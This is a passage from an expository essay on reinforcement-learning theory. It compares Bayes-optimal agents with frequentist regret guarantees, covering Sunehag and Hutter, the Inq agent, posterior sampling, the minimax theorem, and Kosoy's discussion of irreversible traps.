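Sunehag and Hutter prove that, after some time, this agent acts optimally at every step if the true environment is in the finite class and discounting is geometric. Each contradiction removes at least one environment from the class, so there can be only finitely many. After the last one, the agent receives exactly what its hypothesis predicts. The predicted value is at least as high as the best value achievable in the true environment, which is never removed, so the agent must be getting the best value available. Its hypothesis may still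 be false, but only about actions the agent never takes.

They also give a finite error bound, which the results of Lattimore and Hutter lack. In terms of values between 0 and 1, the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than ε below the best attainable value is at most

|H| · ln(1/ε) / (1 − γ)

where |H| is the number of environments in the class. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is about 460 steps per environment, or 4,600 steps for a class of ten. The reason is that the agent can fall short by more than ε only if a contradiction lies within its horizon, so each discarded environment accounts for at most one such stretch.

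In a stochastic environment, the agent's experience may never rule out a false hypothesis completely. Sunehag and Hutter therefore have the agent discard an environment when the probability it gives to that experience falls below a fraction z of the highest probability given by any environment in the class. If the class H is finite and contains the true environment, the agent eventually comes within any chosen distance of the optimum with probability at least 1 − z(|H| − 1). For ten environments and z = 0.001, that probability is at least 0.991. The remaining risk is that an unlikely series of observations leads the agent to discard the true environment.

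An error bound proportional to the number of environments quickly becomes useless as the class grows, although no agent can do better in general. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, improve the bound for classes whose environments share parts. They call these parts *laws*, and each law predicts only some aspect of what happens. For example, a control panel might have 20 switches, each of which works either normally or in reverse. There are 2²⁰ possible panels, more than a million, but only 40 laws, two for each switch. For deterministic environments, Sunehag and Hutter prove error bounds proportional to the number of laws. For countably infinite classes, they let the agent add environments to its list over time, and the error bound depends on how fast it adds them.

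Whether optimism is rational depends on the axioms one accepts. Sunehag and Hutter show that the strictest version of their axioms permits only Bayesian agents, and they loosen the axioms to permit optimism. In their example, an agent knows that one option returns between 0.7 and 0.8 and another returns between 0.2 and 0.85. If all values in each range are equally likely, the first is better on average, at 0.75 against 0.525, and a Bayesian facing a single choice must take it. An optimist may take the second because it could turn out to be better, which is reasonable if the agent will face the same choice many times and can switch back. An optimist would still never choose an option that returns between 0 and 0.3, whereas an agent that explores only to reduce its uncertainty might.

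### A strongly optimal agent

Whether agents that act partly at random could meet the strong standard remained an open question. The environment ν in Lattimore and Hutter's argument requires a time T after which the agent stops exploring. There need not be such a time for an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t, because it explores infinitely often even though the probability goes to zero. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) had already shown that the expected shortfall of posterior sampling goes to zero in countable classes of stochastic environments, but this is weaker than convergence with probability 1.

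Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, proved that one agent does meet the strong standard with probability 1 in every computable stochastic environment. They call it Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

- The true environment is in the agent's class, and the prior gives every environment in the class some weight. The proof also uses a prior with finite entropy, which means that the agent starts with only a finite amount to learn on average.
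- The agent has a bounded horizon, so it does not become more and more far-sighted as it ages. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition.
- The agent can choose its actions at random.

Inq usually takes the action with the highest expected value under its current beliefs, as AIXI does. But it also considers "expeditions" of every length m, which are m-step plans chosen to teach it as much as possible about its environment. Cohen and colleagues measure information gain by how far the agent's beliefs would shift. At each step, the probability of following a given expedition is proportional to its expected information gain, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m + 1)).

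As long as Inq gives ν some weight, a test of ν would be informative, so Inq will eventually complete one unless other evidence settles the matter first. Because the information to be gained is finite, the expected gain from every expedition goes to zero, and with it the total probability of exploring. By then Inq can predict the results of any plan over a fixed horizon almost correctly, including plans it does not follow, so its usual actions become nearly optimal.

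Inq would also be slow, because it decides at random at every step whether to continue an expedition. To complete a 29-step expedition, it must choose to continue at each of the 29 steps, with a probability of at most 1 in 25,230 each time. Cohen and colleagues chose this design because an agent that committed to long expeditions would repeatedly suffer large drops in value. Inq is not computable, nor is any other policy that meets the strong standard for this class. Cohen and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no agent with an unbounded horizon could meet that standard.

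Programmers can approximate Inq for small classes of environments. Cohen and colleagues tested a version that planned six steps ahead in grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, where one cell gave a reward with probability 0.75. Averaged over 50 simulations, Inq did about as well in the smaller grid as posterior sampling and a third agent, BayesExp. In the larger grid, it matched BayesExp and did better than posterior sampling, which acted randomly whenever it sampled an environment where the reward was too far away to plan for. These experiments show that the exploration method is usable, but they provide little evidence about environments in general, because good exploration in a grid mostly consists of visiting new cells.

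Inq seeks information whether or not that information could affect rewards. *Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes a measure of exploration that takes rewards into account, and uses it to derive a necessary and sufficient criterion for asymptotic optimality.

All these long-run results share a weakness, which is that an agent can satisfy them even if it ruins its prospects on the first step. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent counts as strongly optimal, and Sunehag and Hutter make the same point about their error bounds. The theorems guarantee only that an agent makes the best of whatever situation it has put itself in. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, this comes much closer to guaranteeing good performance.

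### Kosoy's case for guarantees

Kosoy wants a guarantee that counts losses from the start. She argues for it more fully in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an update on her research programme, where she gives three reasons why a theory of intelligent agents needs frequentist guarantees.

Kosoy's first reason is that learning is a central ability of intelligent agents, and a frequentist guarantee expresses what it means to learn. On her account, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. Learning which of several hypotheses is true therefore means converging to optimal behaviour for whichever one is true. The bandit example shows why the guarantee must cover the whole class. An agent that always pulls the left arm behaves optimally when the left arm is better, but it has not learned anything, because it would still pull the left arm if the right arm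 were better. We can also use a regret bound to work out how much experience the agent needs. Kosoy considers this essential for AI alignment, because the designers of an AI system that is supposed to learn human values need to know that it can do so in a practical amount of time.

Second, we observe only one universe. An agent with a high average over many possible universes may do badly in ours, as policy P did in environments B and C of the earlier example. Kosoy adds that, conversely, it is not clear why algorithms that do well in our universe should be Bayes-optimal. This argument supports regret bounds only if the guarantee covers our universe. Kosoy accepts that the actual universe is not in the class of any realistic agent, and her later theory, infra-Bayesianism, redefines regret for that case.

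The third reason is that humans can write code and design rockets, even though natural selection favoured them for doing well at tasks such as gathering berries and escaping from lions. Kosoy takes this as a hint that some frequentist guarantee is a key property of intelligent agents. The evidence is indirect because rockets and berries obey the same physics, so success at both kinds of task does not establish success in a very different environment.

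Kosoy would also like guarantees for several interacting agents, for example that their behaviour converges to a solution studied in game theory, or that each agent gets at least a certain expected utility.

If these reasons are right, one could call an agent intelligent if its regret falls at least as fast as a chosen rate, as the horizon grows, in every environment of a chosen class. Both the class and the rate are hard to choose. The bandit agent with its fixed trial meets a respectable bound for two-armed bandits, but nobody would call it intelligent. No agent can learn the class of all computable environments, because in some of them a first mistake does permanent harm. A suitable class must be broad enough to require general ability and narrow enough for some agent to succeed in all of it. Unlike Legg and Hutter's definition, this one doesn't give each agent a number, so it needs a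 further rule to rank two agents when each has lower regret than the other in some environments.

### Ranking agents by the hardest class they pass

Hibbard proposed a ranking of this kind in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011). He repeated his complaint that Legg and Hutter's measure gives hard environments too little weight. He also objected that it counts rewards from the first step, whereas we give people time to learn before we judge their intelligence.

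Hibbard's alternative uses a guessing game. In each round, the environment, which he calls an *evader*, produces a 0 or a 1, and the agent tries to guess it. Each then sees what the other did. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. It passes the test against an evader if, from some round onwards, it always guesses correctly.

Hibbard sorts the evaders into levels by size. In his simpler version, both players are machines with a finite number of internal states, and level m contains every evader with at most m states. An agent's intelligence is the greatest m for which it passes against every evader at that level. Level 1 contains four evaders: one always produces 0, one always produces 1, one repeats the agent's previous guess, and one reverses it. An agent that cannot learn to predict all four has an intelligence of 0, even if it can predict many evaders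 with more states.

For every level, some finite agent passes. It keeps a list of all the evaders at that level and guesses according to the first one its experience has not contradicted. But every finite agent fails at some level, because an evader can run a copy of the agent and always produce the opposite of its next guess. Each finite agent therefore has a finite score, and there is no highest score. Hibbard proves similar results for a second version, in which the levels limit the evaders' computing time.

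Because level m is finite, an agent that passes it stops making mistakes against every evader at that level after some round t. Hibbard uses the pair (m, t) as a finer measure, in which a higher m and a lower t indicate more intelligence. A player who knows the evader can guess correctly in every round and has a value of 1. The agent can lose at most the first t rounds, so its regret is at most 1 − γᵗ against every evader at level m. If t = 100 and γ = 0.999, this bound is about 0.095. The bound goes to zero as γ approaches one, so every level is a learnable class.

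Hibbard's measure avoids both the prior and the dominance of a few simple environments. But it depends on how we sort the environments, and sorting by number of states gives a different order from sorting by computing time. It also rewards computing power, because the list-keeping agent for level 10 would have to simulate about 10²⁷ evaders, if we count every possible combination of rule table and starting state. Hibbard regards computing resources as an important component of intelligence, whereas Legg and Hutter deliberately left them out of their definition.

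Guarantees are also unusually easy to obtain in the guessing game because, unlike in many real decisions, a mistake never reduces what the agent can still achieve. Whatever the agent has guessed so far, a player who understood the evader could win every remaining round.

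## How the two criteria constrain each other

An agent with low Bayesian regret cannot have high regret in any environment that carries much weight. Bayesian regret is a weighted sum of regrets, none of which can be negative. Leaving out every term except the one for environment μ can therefore only make the sum smaller:

w(μ) · R(π, μ) ≤ BR(π)

Dividing by the weight gives a bound on the regret in that environment:

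R(π, μ) ≤ BR(π) / w(μ)

Policy P from the earlier example has a Bayesian regret of 0.09. This limits its regret to at most 0.1 in environment A, which has a weight of 0.90. In environment B, which has a weight of 0.09, the limit is 1. Regret can never exceed 1 anyway, so the limit adds no constraint there, and P's actual regret is 0.9. Bayesian regret is also never higher than the worst regret across environments, because the weights sum to at most one.

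### Bayes-optimal agents learn every learnable class

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves a theorem about countable classes of environments under priors that give every environment nonzero weight. As γ approaches one, the Bayesian regret of a family of policies goes to zero exactly when its regret goes to zero in each environment.

The inequality above proves one half, since w(μ) stays the same while the Bayesian regret shrinks. For the other half, let ε be any small positive number. As in Hibbard's argument about universal intelligence, all but finitely many environments have so little weight that together they add at most ε/2 to the Bayesian regret. Once γ is close enough to one, the regret in each of the remaining environments is below ε/2, so the Bayesian regret is below ε.

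Bayes-optimal policies therefore learn every learnable countable class, under any prior that gives every environment some weight. Any family of policies that learns the class has Bayesian regret that goes to zero. The Bayes-optimal policies have Bayesian regret at least as low, so theirs goes to zero too. Since every environment has some weight, their regret in each one also goes to zero. An agent that only maximizes its average performance thus also meets the long-horizon standard that Kosoy preferred. The dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter do not contradict this, because they are defined over the class of all computable environments, which is not learnable.

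Because this result divides by w(μ), the bound is weak for environments with low weight. For a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the division multiplies the bound by about a million. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 there, the agent would need a Bayesian regret below about one ten-millionth. Under a universal prior, each additional bit of complexity doubles the factor.

The regret can be much lower than the bound. In the keypad example, suppose the codes 1, 2, 3, ... have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... The Bayes-optimal agent tries them in order, and at γ = 0.9999 its Bayesian regret is about 0.0001. For code 10, the bound is about 0.10, but the regret is about 0.0009.

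A Bayes-optimal agent also satisfies any regret bound that another policy satisfies, once the bound is divided by the weight the agent gives the environment. The bandit agent that tried each arm 1,000 times lost at most 100.4 over 100,000 rounds, whichever arm was better, so the Bayes-optimal agent's weighted average loss is also at most 100.4. If it gives each of the two environments a weight of one half, it loses at most 200.8 in either. If it gives one of them a weight of only 0.01, the bound there is 10,040, which guarantees nothing, because even an agent that always pulls the worse arm loses only 10,000.

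### A safe arm and an unknown arm

At a fixed discount factor, the two criteria can recommend different actions. Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while an unknown arm always gives 1 in world G and 0 in world B. The agent assigns prior probability p to G. The agent learns nothing from pulling the safe arm, so if the unknown arm is not worth trying now, it will not become worth trying later.

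An agent that never tries the unknown arm has a value of 0.5. An agent that tries it at once has a value of 1 in G. In B it gets nothing on the first step and 0.5 on every later step, for a value of γ/2. Trying is better on average if

p + (1 − p) · γ/2 > 1/2, which means p > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.091. An agent with p = 0.05 therefore never tries the unknown arm, and if the world is G, it loses half the attainable value forever. Its Bayesian regret is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Dividing that by the weight of G gives exactly 0.5, which is its loss in G, so the general bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. At γ = 0.99 the threshold falls to about 0.0099, and the same agent tries the unknown arm on its first step.

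Under this condition, the agent tries the unknown arm only if its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps, exceeds the odds against G. At p = 0.05 the odds are 19 to 1, so the agent tries the arm with a horizon of 100 steps but not with one of 10. With a prior of 2⁻²⁰, the agent would need a horizon of more than a million steps.

This also explains why Orseau's theorem is compatible with the theorem on learnable classes. Orseau kept γ fixed and let the agent run for longer, but more time does not help an agent that has stopped experimenting. If γ instead approaches one, each possibility with nonzero weight in a learnable class eventually becomes worth testing.

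Economists call such an outcome incomplete learning. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) traces the question to Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974). Rothschild considered a seller who does not know how demand depends on price, chooses among a finite number of prices and discounts future profits. He showed that this seller may never learn the true demand, even when following the optimal policy. In 1984, Andrew McLennan extended the result to sellers who can choose any price in a range.

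In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the probability of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. At a price of 1 it is 0.5 under both formulas, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's beliefs. That price earns an average of 0.5 per customer, while the best price would earn about 0.544 under the steeper formula and 0.533 under the flatter one. A seller who gives the flatter formula a probability of 2/3 and maximizes the expected profit from the next customer will charge exactly 1 forever.

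This seller looks only one customer ahead, but McLennan found demand curves for which even the optimal policy for a seller who discounts future revenue can settle on an uninformative price. Harrison and colleagues describe two modified versions of the short-sighted policy that avoid the problem. Their expected total loss relative to a seller who knows the demand stays below a constant, however many customers arrive.

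### The least favourable prior

A designer who cares about the worst case would treat the choice between the two arms differently. At γ = 0.9, the regrets are as follows:

| Policy | Regret in G | Regret in B | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try the unknown arm | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Try it at once | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Try it at once with probability 10/11, otherwise never | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

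No policy has a worst regret below 1/22, or about 0.045. If an agent gives G a prior probability of 1/11, which is exactly the threshold, then trying at once, waiting before trying, and never trying all have a Bayesian regret of 1/22, and no policy has a lower one. Worst regret is never lower than Bayesian regret, so the same bound applies to it.

This equality is an instance of the *minimax theorem*. The lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve equals the Bayesian regret of the best policy under the *least favourable prior*, the prior that maximizes this Bayesian regret. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) derives such a result for finite sets of environments from John von Neumann's theorem on two-player games. In the game, an experimenter chooses a policy, nature chooses an environment, and each may choose at random. Without randomization,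 the lowest worst-case regret in the table would be 0.05, and the equality would fail.

The equality needs further conditions when the class of environments is infinite. In *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024) prove it for Markov decision processes with a fixed number of steps, where the agent sees the current state and the next state depends only on that state and the agent's action. They assume that regret is bounded and changes continuously from one environment to another. They also assume that the set of environments is compact, which means, roughly, that no sequence of environments in the set can approach a limit outside it.

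The keypad class shows what can happen without compactness. At γ = 0.99, every policy has a regret close to 0.99 for large enough codes. If the first 1,000 codes are equally likely, the best policy has a Bayesian regret of about 0.89, and with 100,000 codes it is about 0.989. This regret approaches 0.99 as the prior spreads over more codes, but no prior reaches it, so there is no least favourable prior.

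In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) study games of fixed length in which an opponent secretly chooses all the outcomes in advance. Assuming only that the number of actions is finite, they prove that the lowest worst-case regret equals the limit that Bayesian regret approaches under priors on finitely many outcome sequences, even if no single prior attains it.

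Researchers can therefore prove a frequentist guarantee by finding one bound on Bayesian regret that holds for every prior. The minimax theorem then implies that some policy meets the same bound in every environment. Lattimore and Szepesvári use this method to show that some policy for a bandit with k arms has regret of at most √(2kn) over n rounds, even when an opponent chooses the rewards. For two arms and 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 632. The earlier calculation for an agent that tried each arm 1,000 times gave about 1,350, and it applied only to arms whose odds never change.

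The proof does not show which policy achieves this, and a policy that is Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior may not. In the table, never trying the unknown arm is Bayes-optimal when G has probability 1/11, but its worst regret is 0.5. Only the right mixture of the policies that tie under that prior has the lowest worst regret.

### Wald's complete class theorem

Another classical result connects the two criteria without singling out the worst case. One policy, or decision procedure, *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the mid-twentieth century, the statistician Abraham Wald proved under various conditions that Bayes-optimal procedures form a *complete class*, which means that for every procedure outside the class, some Bayes-optimal procedure dominates it.

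With two environments, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its regrets in G and B. Choosing at random between two policies gives the points on the line segment between them, so the plotted region is convex. The undominated policies lie on its lower-left edge, and through each we can draw a straight line that does not cut into the region. The slope of this line gives the weights of a prior under which that policy is Bayes-optimal. In the example, the edge runs from never trying the unknown arm to trying it at once, and its slope corresponds to a probability of 1/11 for G. A policy that always pulls the unknown arm twice before deciding lies above the edge, because it has more regret in B and no less in G.

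*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) notes that Bayes-optimal procedures generally do not form a complete class when the set of possibilities is not compact. Wald therefore widened the class to include procedures that come arbitrarily close to Bayes-optimality as the prior varies.

For a finite class, requiring a regret bound never means giving up Bayes-optimality, because for any policy that meets the bound, some policy that is Bayes-optimal under some prior does at least as well in every environment. But that prior need not be a belief that anyone holds. In the safe-arm example, the mixture with the lowest worst-case regret is Bayes-optimal only if G has a probability of 1/11 at γ = 0.9 and 1/101 at γ = 0.99, and a reasonable belief about the world would not change with the agent's patience. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one undominated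 policy to another, and the policy of never trying the unknown arm is itself undominated. The theorem would exclude no policies in the class of all computable environments, where Leike and Hutter showed that no policy dominates any other.

### The cost of computing a Bayes-optimal policy

These theorems don't account for computation. A Bayes-optimal agent must plan its actions, what it may learn from them, and how it would respond to each thing it might learn. With two actions and two possible outcomes per step, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible histories of 100 steps. In simple bandits the agent can count each arm's successes and failures instead, but in general there is no such shortcut. Even the pricing problem with two possible demand curves had no known exact solution when Harrison and colleagues wrote about it. Their modified policies did so well in simulations that they saw no practical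 point in looking for one.

Kosoy's conjecture in the 2018 exchange was only about approaching Bayes-optimality as γ goes to one, because she regarded exact Bayes-optimality as intractable even for a few small Markov decision processes. She conjectured that approaching it was feasible for certain learnable classes with a small number of hypotheses that are each easy to plan for.

Learnable classes are easier because any algorithm that learns one has Bayesian regret that goes to zero. The Bayes-optimal policy cannot have regret below zero, so the gap between their regrets disappears, and the algorithm never has to calculate the value of information exactly. If the class is not learnable, there is some prior for which even the lowest possible Bayesian regret does not go to zero. To approach that minimum, an agent may have to choose correctly which irreversible mistakes to risk, and it can no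 longer aim for low regret in every environment instead.

This supports the conjecture but does not prove it, and Kosoy said she would also be interested in a refutation. If she is right, AIXI is a poor model for any algorithm that people could run, even if average performance is a good definition of intelligence.

### Posterior sampling

Kosoy's example of a feasible method was posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment. In the version for general environments, the agent keeps to that policy for about one effective horizon, then updates its beliefs on everything it has observed and draws again.

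The agent plans for one environment at a time, as if it knew that environment to be the true one. It explores because it sometimes draws an unlikely hypothesis and acts on it. In the safe-arm example, if it draws afresh at every step, it has a 5 percent chance each time of drawing G and trying the unknown arm, so it eventually finds out whether G is true, even at γ = 0.9.

In other environments, drawing afresh at every step would be a mistake. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent had to choose down 29 times in a row to unlock a reward. If the environment with the reward has a weight of 0.3, an agent that draws once per horizon starts the full experiment with probability 0.3. An agent that draws at every step would have to draw that environment 29 times in a row, and the probability of this is less than one in a thousand trillion.

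Jan Leike, Tor Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Marcus Hutter proved the result about expected shortfall in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. Their proof relies on the weights eventually converging. Once they have, the environments that keep their weight must correctly predict what happens under any policy the agent still uses. Suppose the true environment is μ and the agent draws ρ. Then ρ predicts almost the right value for its own best policy, and also for the best policy for μ, which the agent still uses when it draws μ. Since ρ's best policy is at least as good as μ's according to ρ, it must be almost as good in μ.

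They also show that the average loss per step, without discounting, goes to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Formally, suppose an agent acts as badly as possible up to step t and then switches to the best policy. As t increases, the value it can expect from then on must approach what it would expect if it had followed the best policy all along. This condition is reasonable if the agent's horizon grows with its age, but more slowly. With a fixed discount factor it is much stronger, because recovery would have to become ever faster. Neither result gives a rate of convergence.

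Posterior sampling can also have a much lower average value than a Bayes-optimal agent. In an example from the same paper, a safe arm always gives a reward slightly below 1. Exactly one of the other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. Suppose the safe arm gives 0.999, γ = 0.99, and there are 100 other arms, each equally likely to be the good one. The Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the safe arm and has a regret of 0.001. Posterior sampling never pulls it, because some other arm is better in every possible environment. Even if it resamples at every step, it tries about 50 arms on average before it finds the good one, and its regret is about 0.37. The Bayes-optimal agent would need almost 50,000 steps to lose as much total reward, far beyond its horizon of 100.

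With a different prior, one agent can do well on both criteria. Hutter's class of environments includes the universal lottery, so a designer can give the lottery a weight of 0.99. No evidence changes that weight, so the agent follows AIXI's policy about 99 percent of the time, and its Legg–Hutter score can come as close to the maximum as the designer likes. The remaining draws still provide enough exploration for its expected shortfall to go to zero in every environment in the class. But nobody could run this agent, because it would have to plan perfectly in arbitrary computable environments.

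### Bayesian methods with frequentist bounds

Posterior sampling still needs a prior, and a bad one can delay learning for a long time. Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, replace the prior with a new artificial belief that the algorithm constructs in each round. Among beliefs close to the previous round's, the algorithm chooses the worst case for its current choice probabilities, under which expected regret is high and the next outcome would reveal little about which arm is best. The algorithm pulls an arm and updates the artificial belief by Bayes' rule. The resulting probability that each arm is best becomes the probability of pulling it in the next round.

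For K arms and T rounds, Xu and Zeevi prove that regret grows no faster than √(KT log K), even if an opponent chooses the payouts. The bound only doubles when the rounds quadruple, so the regret per round goes to zero. Their method is a practical counterpart of the least favourable prior. They avoid tied policies by using an objective for which each belief has only one best response, and they prove that the best response to the worst belief then also has the best worst case.

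A simplified version for payouts of 0 or 1 needs only a short formula. With a learning rate of 0.1, an arm's probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.525 after a payout and falls to 0.475 after none. A probability of 0.1 rises to 0.151 or falls to 0.061, because the algorithm gives more weight to results from arms it rarely pulls. The other arms share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before.

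Xu and Zeevi tested this version on bandits with 16 arms. When the reward probabilities were fixed, it did about as well as posterior sampling. When they changed three times, it did about as well as posterior sampling that was given the restart times. It also beat EXP3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, on rewards taken from a Jackson Pollock painting. These are small simulations, and the best learning rate differed between problems.

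Neu, Papini and Schwartz (2024), in *Optimistic Information-Directed Sampling*, modify a Bayesian algorithm by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy that chooses actions by comparing expected regret with expected information gain. The original algorithm's guarantee holds only on average, for environments drawn from the prior. Neu and colleagues keep a prior, but in every round they multiply the weight of each hypothesis by an extra factor that is larger when the best attainable result under that hypothesis is better.

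In the safe-arm example, suppose the size of the tilt is 0.1. The best attainable reward is 1 in G and 0.5 in B, so the odds in favour of G rise by about 5 percent per round, even though the safe arm provides no evidence. Odds of 19 to 1 against G become even after about 59 rounds, so the agent cannot ignore the unknown arm forever.

With this change, Neu and colleagues prove regret bounds for contextual bandits, where the agent receives some information before each choice. The bounds hold for each hypothesis in a known class. Regret in this setting compares the agent's choice with the best one available in that round, so it does not count how an action worsens the situations the agent meets later.

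## Irreversible mistakes and the limits of guarantees

In bandits and guessing games, a mistake affects only the round in which the agent makes it. In the 2018 exchange, Kosoy used a panel with two buttons to show what happens when mistakes are irreversible. One button sends the agent to heaven and the other to hell. The agent can't tell which is which without pressing one, and if it doesn't choose within a minute, it goes to hell.

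The panel could be either of two environments. In X, button A leads to heaven, and in Y, button B does. Suppose heaven gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and hell gives 0. The agent learns nothing before it chooses, so only its probability of pressing each button matters:

| Policy | Regret in X | Regret in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Press A | 0 | 1 |
| Press B | 1 | 0 |
| Press A with probability p, otherwise B | 1 − p | p |
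| Let the minute pass | 1 | 1 |

In the third row the two regrets add up to 1, so no policy keeps both below one half. A longer horizon doesn't help, because an agent that presses the wrong button here loses everything, whatever γ is. In the earlier example, trying the unknown arm risked only one step's reward, which matters less and less as γ approaches one. Therefore, no family of policies can learn a class that contains both X and Y.

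Adding environments to such a class can't make it learnable, because the regret would still have to go to zero in both X and Y. Short programs can describe X and Y, so the class of all computable environments contains them and is not learnable either.

The average criterion still selects an action once the environments have weights. If X has a weight of 0.7 and Y has 0.3, pressing A has an average value of 0.7 and pressing B has 0.3, so the Bayes-optimal agent presses A. Its Bayesian regret is 0.3 at every discount factor, and its regret is 1 if the true environment is Y. This choice is only as good as the weights. Under a universal prior, they depend on the reference machine, so AIXI might press A on one machine and B on another.

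Even when a Bayes-optimal policy exists, it may be too hard to compute. In the 2023 update of her agenda, Kosoy reports that finding one is NP-hard when environments can contain traps, even for a few small deterministic environments. Computer scientists know of no efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most doubt that one exists.

### What counts as a trap

Kosoy calls an action a *trap* if taking it loses long-term value on average. This definition compares the available actions, so if every course of action leads to the heat death of the universe, no action is a trap on that account. The commenter had taken the word to mean a set of states that the agent cannot leave. In that sense, the second law of thermodynamics would put traps everywhere, because an isolated system does not return from high entropy to low entropy. Kosoy's definition is exact only in the limit as γ approaches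 one. At a fixed γ it becomes fuzzy, and a trap is an action that loses a substantial part of the attainable value.

An action that destroys the agent is usually a trap, and it is particularly hard for learning theory to handle because the agent cannot learn from it afterwards. Other agents also create traps because they remember what was done to them. For example, a merchant who cheats a customer once may never get that customer back.

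Whether an action is a trap also depends on how we describe the agent's ignorance. Suppose there is only one environment, and a fair coin inside it decides which button leads to heaven. Each button then has an expected value of 1/2. Even a policy chosen with full knowledge of this environment can do no better, because that knowledge includes the coin's odds but not its outcome. Pressing either button therefore has zero regret and neither is a trap, although the agent still goes to hell half the time. If A leads to heaven with probability 0.7 instead, pressing B is a trap again, but its regret is 0.4 rather than 1.

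The trap disappears because the uncertainty now counts as chance in the world rather than as the agent's ignorance, which is also why policy P's regret disappeared in the earlier lottery. Similarly, any single environment forms a learnable class by itself, because its optimal policy has no regret there. Learnability therefore excludes only certain combinations of environments, not any particular environment.

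### Restricting the class or giving up the guarantee

Kosoy asked the commenter what assumption could rule out X or Y, or both if we want to treat the buttons alike. The commenter would rule out neither. In the commenter's view, asymptotic optimality suits limited optimization problems but not steering a civilization, where an agent should simply maximise expected utility.

The commenter's examples were nuclear war and CFCs, the industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. People have to avoid nuclear war by reasoning about it, because they cannot learn to avoid it by trial and error. Dealing with CFCs took scientific and policy knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. The commenter argued that such knowledge generalizes better than learning theory can prove.

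Kosoy replied that her notion of learning includes this kind of thinking. An agent using posterior sampling, for example, does not have to try an action that its beliefs already rule out. She also considered CFCs weak evidence, because they did not give any small group an easy way to destroy humanity and, as far as she knew, people acted only after some damage was apparent.

The commenter then asked what happens when an AI's beliefs almost rule out an action. Suppose an AI assigns a 5 percent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. In each learning period, posterior sampling would have a 5 percent chance of drawing this hypothesis and starting a war. If the AI's beliefs stayed the same, the probability of war would reach about 64 percent after 20 periods. A Bayes-optimal agent would never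 start a war if the possible gain and loss were similar in size.

Kosoy expected the agent to discard the hypothesis before acting on it. The agent's initial policy would mostly avoid war, so it would lose value much faster if war were good than if war were bad. She thought an algorithm could penalize a hypothesis for this reason, though she had not worked out how. Such an algorithm would drop the hypothesis without evidence against it, so it would in effect assume something about the world.

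### Favorable environments

Kosoy called such an assumption "favorability". In its simplest form, the assumption is that some baseline policy is already fairly safe. She suggested that a single person or small group can rarely lead all of humanity into a trap, and that large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual policy at once. Human history would then resemble a long series of trials, each lasting a lifetime, in which people pass on what they have learned.

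An agent can limit its risk of falling into a trap by staying close to a baseline policy that rarely does so. Suppose the baseline has at most a one-in-a-million chance of falling into a trap during some period, and the agent never makes any course of events more than 100 times as likely as the baseline does. The agent's own risk in that period is then at most one in 10,000.

Assuming that a safe baseline exists excludes very little because, as Kosoy noted, every learnable class has one, the algorithm that learns it. The assumption is informative only if the baseline is limited in some way, for instance in its computing power. The commenter also questioned whether the past had been so safe. Most species have gone extinct, and a disaster that killed 99 percent of people would be unacceptable even if the survivors could rebuild. Kosoy said the hypothesis is a bad sign for surviving the risks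 of AI, though she called this very speculative.

She also suggested that agents might explore reality in layers. A weak learner rarely falls into traps, and its discoveries make it safe to run a stronger learner, which does the same for a still stronger one. Evolution, humanity and individual people might form such a sequence. The commenter objected that people cannot fully explore even their present layer, because this would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy answered that she meant the opposite, since we have already learned enough from earlier layers to know that nuclear war is a bad idea.

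The commenter was happy for Kosoy to study environments of this kind but did not expect our world to be one, so would not consider an algorithm safe if it could handle only those. Kosoy saw a further difficulty, because whether agents know enough by the time they meet a trap depends on the whole prior, not on any one environment. The assumption may therefore amount to little more than assuming that the prior is learnable.

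In a third version, the environment is effectively reversible for the human species as long as nobody pushes it too hard in an unusual direction. The laws of thermodynamics rule out true reversibility, but a long-lasting energy source such as the sun allows living things to repair a lot of damage. Kosoy thought this version covered several features of our universe that the commenter had proposed to explain why traps are often avoidable. These included locality (actions mostly affect what is nearby) and dissipation (disturbances tend to die down).

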